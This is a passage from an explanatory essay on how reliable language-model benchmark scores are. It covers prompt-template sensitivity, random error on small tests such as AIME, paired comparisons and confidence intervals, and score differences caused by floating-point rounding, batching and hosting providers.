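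The likely cause is a mismatch between a model's first token and its written answer. One of the multiple-choice templates, for example, tells the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", so the first token isn't the choice. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* shows this mismatch more directly. When the prompt asked five small models to reason before answering, a scorer that read only the first character of each reply gave them between 10% and 20% on ARC-Challenge. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average.

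Sclar and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because their main scoring rule considered only the valid answers and did not require the model to write one. That rule could still produce artefacts, since Hua and colleagues found large ones with a rule that also compared the options' probabilities. The stereotype task is a good reason to suspect that it did. When Sclar and colleagues scored the text that the model wrote for this task, the order of the two formats reversed: the one with colons scored 61.2%, and the one without scored 33.2%. The model often wrote the right answer under the format with colons, so the 4.3% it scored with that format under the main rule must understate its ability on the task.

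Across all the tasks, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when the written answer had to match, partly because some formats led models to write no valid answer. So scoring can account for part of the sensitivity in the 2023 results, but it is unclear how much. Hua and colleagues retested two older chat models, and scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 points to 1.8. But they didn't repeat Sclar and colleagues' tasks or test the base versions of LLaMA-2.

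### When the format is part of the task

A judge can also hide a failure to follow the requested format. In their sample judging prompt, Hua and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. If a template asks for "Answer: B" and the model writes a paragraph ending in B, the judge marks it correct. That is sensible if a person will read the reply, but a payroll program that expects exactly one letter may be unable to use the paragraph.

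Some instructions are only about form. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers with an exact number of words and had a program count them. Here are the average results for eleven models on 100 tasks:

| Instruction, where N is the required number | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
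| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

People broadly agreed that the wordings meant the same thing. A judge that checked only whether the answers were true would have missed the 20-point difference. That difference can't be an artefact of rigid matching, because the user asked for a specific length. Negative wording lowered scores, but so did a positive instruction that put the number at the end of a longer sentence, which reduced the score from 54.9% to 36.7% in a comparison of nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N".

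GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off in this experiment, and all the models could use at most 120 tokens per answer. A model that could draft an answer and count its words might do much better.

Evaluators who care about both content and form can report a separate score for each. A model used as a judge also needs checking, because the wording of its prompt can affect its verdicts. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare four models using 100 differently worded prompts, and the ranking changed in 36% of them.

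Hua and colleagues had good evidence that their judge was reliable on the benchmarks they used. Three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, and their majority verdicts usually matched the judge's. But the students' marks also show that averages can stay stable while individual answers change. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the 50 sampled questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. Similarly, in *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, models had about the same accuracy on the original and reworded problems, but the weaker ones got both versions of a problem right noticeably less often. The newest models were more consistent.

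### Newer models

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared four programs that evaluate models on GPQA Diamond. All used the same questions, but their instructions and default temperatures differed.

| Program | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | step-by-step thinking | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter | 0.5 |
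| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | the final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | a last line with the letter | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a real effect of a few points is still possible, but a 76-point effect on this model and benchmark is very unlikely.

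In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested three prompts on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission exam. One just asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, Ku showed statistically that the differences were smaller than 2 points. Two small reasoning models, which scored between 56% and 64%, also showed no significant differences, but Ku couldn't rule out a gap of 2 points. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so the result for GPT-5 might not hold on a harder exam.

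Rougher changes to the prompt have larger effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst variation for each type of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
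|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

The extra characters, such as quotation marks and line breaks, are closest to the changes that Sclar and colleagues made. These characters hurt the two commercial models much less than the small Llama. Typos hurt all three models, but they make a question harder to read as well as changing its format. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, and picking the worst of several single runs exaggerates the drops.

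Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little with the most damaging changes, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy drop from 2.8 points to 2.4. For current models on ordinary exam questions, changing the template thus usually seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison.

### Average, best or worst prompt

An evaluator who has scores for many prompts must decide which to report. Suppose one model scores 70% with every prompt, while another ranges from 50% to 80% and averages 68%. The first model has the higher average and minimum, but the second has the higher maximum.

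The average or median helps predict what typical users will get, if the tested prompts resemble theirs. A company building a product around one carefully chosen prompt may reasonably prefer the second model. The best prompt also matters in a test for dangerous abilities, because someone determined to misuse a model can keep trying new wordings. The low end of the range matters more for a public service whose users know nothing about prompting.

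The best and worst scores depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries, so Polo and colleagues suggest using percentiles instead: the 95th for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the 50th for typical use and the 5th for an inexperienced user. Evaluators also need to test the highest-scoring prompt on new questions, because its score may be partly due to luck.

Percentiles still depend on which prompts are in the collection. Adding a hundred prompts full of typos would lower the 5th percentile even if the model stayed the same. PromptEval starts from a fixed collection, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

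## Random error on a thirty-question mathematics test

A model that samples its answers can score differently each time it takes the same test with the same prompt, because its solutions vary. The effect is largest on short tests, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that became a standard measure of reasoning models. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

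### Repeated runs of the same test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They ran each model 20 times on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on the two smallest tests.

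Larger models' scores also vary between runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored between 30% and 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 70% and 100%. These ranges come from smoothed curves, which may widen them slightly. Even when averaged over five runs, the same model's score could differ by 5 to 10 percentage points from one average to another.

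Published AIME scores at the time were based on anywhere from one to 64 runs. Researchers used many of these scores to support claims about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Several groups had applied it to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model. The developers of the Open-RS models, for example, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models with ten seeds each. The table shows each model's average score and the standard deviation between runs.

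| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

On AIME 2024, the gains all fell within the range of scores that R1-Distill-1.5B reached in different runs. A lucky run of the unchanged model could have been mistaken for an improvement from a new training method. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better across their benchmarks.

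The contest has since become too easy for the best models. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* ranking with 98.13%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. But small tests remain common because hard problems are expensive to write. MLE-bench, for example, tests machine-learning engineering with 75 tasks.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a randomly chosen problem. It scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

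p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

Averaging N independent answers divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1−p) / N )

For a true accuracy of p = 0.3 on N = 30 problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.21/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. About 95% of scores should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 46%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 problems.

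The formula also limits the standard deviation for 30 independent answers to 9.1 points, because p(1−p) is never above 0.25. The 15 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues report is therefore probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In their results with ten seeds, every standard deviation on AIME 2024 is below 9 points.

Many of the standard deviations are also well below 8.4 points, even for models that score about 30%. R1-Distill-1.5B's was 4.8. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), 128 runs of another model on AIME 2024 averaged 27.7%, and their spread implies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points for a single run. The formula gives a higher value because it describes how scores would vary if every run used 30 new problems, whereas these runs all used the same 30.

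### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a paper updated in 2026, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions and not another equally good set. If pᵢ is the chance that the model solves question i, the total variance of one answer is

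p(1−p) = average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across questions

The first term on the right is the prediction variance and the second is the data variance. Consider an imaginary test on which a model solves 6 questions 90% of the time, 12 questions 30% of the time and 12 questions never:

| Questions | Chance of solving each, pᵢ | pᵢ(1−pᵢ) | (pᵢ − 0.30)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
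| 12 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average over all 30 | 0.30 | 0.102 | 0.108 |

The two variances add up to 0.21, as the formula requires. Repeated runs on these 30 questions show only the prediction noise, which is √(0.102/30), or 5.8 points, close to the 5.7 points above.

The mix of questions is invented but realistic. Wang found that on many benchmarks a simple curve describes how the chance of success is distributed across questions. For a model with 30% accuracy, that curve gives a prediction variance of 0.105.

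### What averaging many runs removes

If an evaluator runs the test K times and averages the scores, the prediction variance shrinks to 0.102/K. The data variance stays at 0.108 because every run uses the same questions. For the imaginary test, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs averaged | For accuracy on these 30 questions | For accuracy on questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
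| 1 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.0 |

The middle column matches measurements on the real test. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points for averages of 16 runs, 1.2 for 32 and 0.7 for 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. Only adding questions can reduce the last column below 6.0. With 120 questions in the same proportions, the limit would be 3.0.

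An easy mistake is to treat every answer as a separate question. Sixty-four runs of the imaginary test produce 1,920 answers, and using N = 1,920 in the formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point. That is too large for accuracy on the 30 questions and six times too small for accuracy on questions of this kind. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. For most models, the resulting intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones.

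The standard deviation between a few runs is a rough estimate. Because the software samples each answer independently, Wang recommends calculating the variance for each question and averaging the results. In Wang's example, a model answers 100 questions at random five times each, and this method makes the typical error of the estimated variance about 22 times smaller.

### The listed questions and questions like them

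Data noise matters only when the score stands for an ability wider than answering the listed questions. Wang gives two examples where the listed questions are all that anyone cares about: a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Solving an open problem is impressive without a larger sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, calls performance on the listed questions "benchmark accuracy" and the wider ability "generalized accuracy."

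AIME is used as a measure of wider abilities, since few people need a model to solve 30 particular contest problems from 2024. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that those problems are widely available online, so a model may have memorized some of them.

STILL-3, which was trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, averaged 6.0 points higher than that model on AIME 2024. Each average comes from ten runs, so the standard error of the difference, counting only prediction noise, is √(5.5² + 4.8²)/√10, or about 2.3 points. The lead is 2.6 standard errors, so STILL-3 is probably better than R1-Distill-1.5B on these 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, but they compare a ten-run average with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points, with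 a standard error of 2.9, could easily be due to chance.

On AIME 2025, STILL-3's lead shrank to 1.7 points, less than one standard error, while DeepScaleR's was 8.0 points, almost the same as before. Hochlehnert and colleagues see the shrinking gains of several models as a sign that training had overfitted them to the older test. That is plausible, but each year's test has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems may explain part of the shrinkage.

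All the models in the table also scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. This is weak evidence of memorization. For a model like the imaginary one, the data noise in the difference between two years' scores is about 6.0 × √2, or 8.5 points. A harder set of problems in 2025 would also lower every model's score.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, much of the data noise cancels out. Suppose a second model matches the imaginary model except that it solves the 12 middle questions 50% of the time instead of 30%. Its accuracy is 38%, 8 points higher than the first model's.

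An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from different tests, so it adds their variances. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the variance of the differences. In terms of the original scores,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models find the same questions hard. Here, the second model's advantage is zero on 18 questions and 0.2 on the other 12, so the advantage varies much less between questions than either model's own accuracy does. The standard errors of the 8-point difference are:

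| Comparison | One run of each model | Very many runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 12.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Paired | 8.7 points | 1.8 points |

Pairing or averaging alone leaves a standard error larger than the difference. Using both makes the difference about 4.5 times its standard error, because pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise.

Wang gives a similar calculation for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, at about 50% accuracy. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

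| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise that remained after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the remaining data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. When only published scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the paired difference, with one answer per question, is about √(p(1−p)/N). For 30 questions at 30% accuracy, that is 8.4 points, close to the 8.7 in the example.

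Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repetition. Across 16 models, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average away. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues calculated those limits for single models, without pairing to remove data noise, and used a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more consistent. Wang saw the same effect of temperature on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

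Pairing and repetition may also not be enough to tell models apart. Zhou and colleagues compared neighboring models in their ranking, using the same problems and five runs each, and couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs.

Averaging scores over repeated runs measures how often a single attempt succeeds, which isn't always what a user needs. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 60% of the time and another that solves every problem 90% of the time. If a user takes the most common of many answers, both models get everything right. With enough runs, even a consistent lead of 61% to 60% becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator has to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter.

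### Related questions and statistical power

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often have many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the ordinary variance a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

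clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the average score over the whole test, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the added term is positive.

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated an ordinary standard error of 0.44 points and one clustered by passage of 1.34, about three times as large. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and clustering the versions of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Translating a test into more languages adds far less information than adding the same number of unrelated questions.

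An evaluator can also calculate in advance whether a test is large enough. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. The "smallest significant difference" in Wang's table is a low bar in this respect, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

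N = 2.8² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. With ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller also considers a test of 198 questions, with prediction variances of 1/6. Increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

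With the variances of the two imaginary models above, a 30-question test run once on each model has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 25 points. With very many runs, it could detect a difference of 5 points equally reliably. The 5-point figure depends on nearly the same questions being hard for both models. If the second model had gained on some questions and lost on others, the data noise would be larger.

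New questions also cost money. Zhou and colleagues estimated that, on their benchmark, a second run per problem becomes worthwhile once writing and checking a new problem costs more than generating about 3.5 answers. Expert-written problems usually cost far more than that, so some repetition makes sense even where its benefit is small.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation is poor for small tests. If a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the score had no uncertainty. When a score is close to either limit, the interval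 can also extend below 0% or above 100%.

An alternative is the Wilson interval. For each possible true accuracy, one calculates the standard error that this accuracy would produce, and the interval contains every accuracy for which the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The results for 30 questions and one run are:

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
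|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

So a model that solves all 30 problems may still have a true accuracy below 90%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the numbers of right and wrong answers. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups was reliable. When two models answered the same few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing of answers, but consider a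 simpler one that ignores it a reasonable alternative.

The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution those methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. The Wilson interval is easier to calculate, but it requires one right-or-wrong result per question, so it doesn't apply directly to scores averaged over many runs.

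### Logits in place of repeated runs

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. Suppose this made the imaginary model give its more likely result, right or wrong, on every question. The model would solve the 6 easy questions and fail the other 24, scoring 20% instead of 30%. The data variance would rise from 0.108 to 0.16, and averaging could no longer reduce the total variance. In practice, the same weights can produce different scores on different hardware even at temperature zero.

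With access to the logits, an evaluator can sometimes remove prediction noise without changing the model's behavior. If the model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of the correct letter is exactly the chance that a sampled reply is correct. Miller recommends using this probability as the score, which gives the same result in one pass through the model as averaging infinitely many runs. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the score by two-thirds compared with grading one sample per question, leaving only the data noise.

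This doesn't work for a reasoning model on AIME, which may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Its chance of being right is

P(right) = Σ P(chain) × P(right answer | chain)

summed over every chain of reasoning that it could write, which is far too many to add up. The logits at the end of one chain give only the second factor, and only for that chain.

Suppose 30% of a model's chains reach the correct number, and after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the number it reached. When the chain is wrong, the correct number gets at most 0.01. The score from the logits is therefore 0.99 about 30% of the time and almost zero otherwise, which is nearly the same as marking the answer right or wrong. Using the logits reduces the variance only from 0.21 to 0.20, so the evaluator needs almost as many runs as without them.

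Experiments support this. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compared seven models' confidence with and without written reasoning on a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. When the models reasoned before answering, the probability of their chosen option rose, and it rose more when that option was wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process both images and text reasoned and answered repeatedly, with their earlier reasoning still in the prompt. After one round, the probability of their answer rose almost to 1, but their accuracy did not improve.

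If an evaluator asked for the number without reasoning, the logits would be informative again, but they would measure how well the model does without reasoning. To find out how often the model solves a problem by reasoning, the evaluator still has to let it write many solutions and count the correct ones.

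## Different scores from the same weights at temperature zero

The same weights and prompt can produce different text on different hardware, and sometimes in different runs on the same hardware, even with greedy decoding, which makes no random choices. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this changes test scores.

### Twelve ways to run one model

They ran four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for language models. They used two or four Nvidia GPUs, either A100s or L40Ss, and processed the questions together in batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each of these 12 configurations in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice, and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, while FP32 uses 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

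| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Scores varied most for the two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning. On AIME, 9.15 points is nearly three problems, but 12 configurations give only a rough estimate of the variation. FP16 didn't always help, but FP32 brought the variation close to zero for every model.

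In BF16, the standard deviation in the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer to a given AIME problem also averaged about 9,200 tokens. This variation makes it harder to show that a new method shortens a model's reasoning.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between to one or the other, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give about 1.0043.

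A language model adds up thousands of products at every step. The software divides this work among GPU cores in a way that depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size. Changing any of these can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the logits.

Rounding differences change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. At one point in an answer, one BF16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The six-point lead in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.125. For logits between 16 and 32, that is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers, so rounding a single logit the other way would be enough to erase the lead.

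Once two runs differ by a word, the model is continuing two different texts, which may use different methods and reach different results. On MATH500, more than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point when the configuration changed in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

### Batch invariance

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though the cores work in parallel. In the software that runs language models, the order of additions rarely depends on which core finishes first.

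A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change a request's output. In a large batch, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish, but in a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across cores and combine the results. Users can't see how busy the server is, so to them the output seems to change at random. Software is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many others are in the batch.

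Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same.

With batch invariance, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short texts, though the lab had not put much work into optimization. Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or with another version of the software.

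FP32 reduces the variation caused by changes of hardware, but it roughly doubles the memory use and running time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time for the calculations. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. They did not test it on models with more than 70 billion weights.

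### Differences between BF16 and FP16

A perfectly repeatable system can still give different answers when the number format changes. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with up to 7 billion weights in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and task.

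They also state exactly when a token changes. Let z be the logits in one format, Δz the change in each logit when the format changes, and v₁ the top token. Another token v overtakes v₁ if

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

The top token changes only if another token's logit gains more on it than the original margin between them. In TinyLlama, the typical change in a logit was 0.026, too small to overturn most margins. The rounding errors inside the network were about as large for answers that diverged as for those that didn't. The two groups differed in their margins, and in 30 of the 59 diverging answers the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16.

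Exact ties are common because BF16 can represent so few distinct values. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) reports them at 1.16% of greedy steps for the median combination of model and text. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer contains about 12 ties.

Different text often leads to the same result. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in BF16 and FP16 for only 26% of the problems, but the two formats had the same pass-or-fail result on 98%. Its results were less stable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of 100 questions, it got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, although its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66%, had results that changed on only 2% of questions, but the two models were also given different prompts.

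A partial remedy is to recompute the final logits in FP32 only when the top two are almost tied. For TinyLlama on GSM8K, this raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%. Recomputing them at every step did slightly worse, at 60%, because it also changed choices that already matched across formats. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, and almost disappeared when the whole model ran in an 8-bit format.

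### Repeatability and correctness

Suppose a model gives "know" and "have" equal probability at the start of a problem, and "know" leads to the right solution while "have" leads to a wrong one. With batch-invariant software, the model will score 1 on every run or 0 on every run, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Neither score shows that the model could easily have gotten the other. The zeros in the FP32 column therefore mean that the score is repeatable, but it can still be an inaccurate measure of the model's mathematical ability.

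FP32 is closer to exact arithmetic than BF16, so there is some reason to treat its score as the correct one. But if a company runs the model in BF16, the FP32 score measures a system its customers don't use.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making identical output the goal. They distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, in which different answers keep appearing with the same frequencies, and from semantic stability, in which the meaning stays the same. They argue that a single fixed answer hides rare but dangerous outputs that repeated sampling would reveal.

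This is a good argument against testing a model with one greedy run, but a weaker one against batch-invariant software, because that software can also sample. An evaluator who records the random seed could draw a thousand varied answers and later reproduce each one, which would make a dangerous output easier to investigate.

### The same weights from different companies

Many people who use open-weight models pay another company to run them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, length limits and the settings they accepted.

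Epoch AI tested whether such differences affect scores by running GPQA Diamond four times on each host of several open models, with everything else held constant. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some of the gaps may be chance on such a small test, but Epoch AI also found definite faults:

- Some hosts returned empty answers, or answers that broke off before the length limit.
- Others had lower length limits than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and several hosts didn't allow that many.
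- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts. The model scored the same at all three levels.
- Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then marked it wrong.

That last rule suits a comparison of hosts, but the resulting scores reflect reliability as well as the quality of the answers. For its public results, Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until none are left. It also found that hosts served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, so the models people most want to compare may have the least reliable scores. How a host divides a model among its GPUs had only a small effect.

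A user can test a host without seeing its software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a host, and as many from the original weights. They measured the similarity of two answers by how often they have the same character in the same position, and then calculated

distance = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the original's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

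If both sets come from the same distribution, the distance is zero on average. For example, if the similarity were 0.30 within the host's answers, 0.20 within the original's and 0.22 between the two sets, the distance would be 0.06. Comparing the original weights with themselves many times shows how large a distance chance alone can produce.

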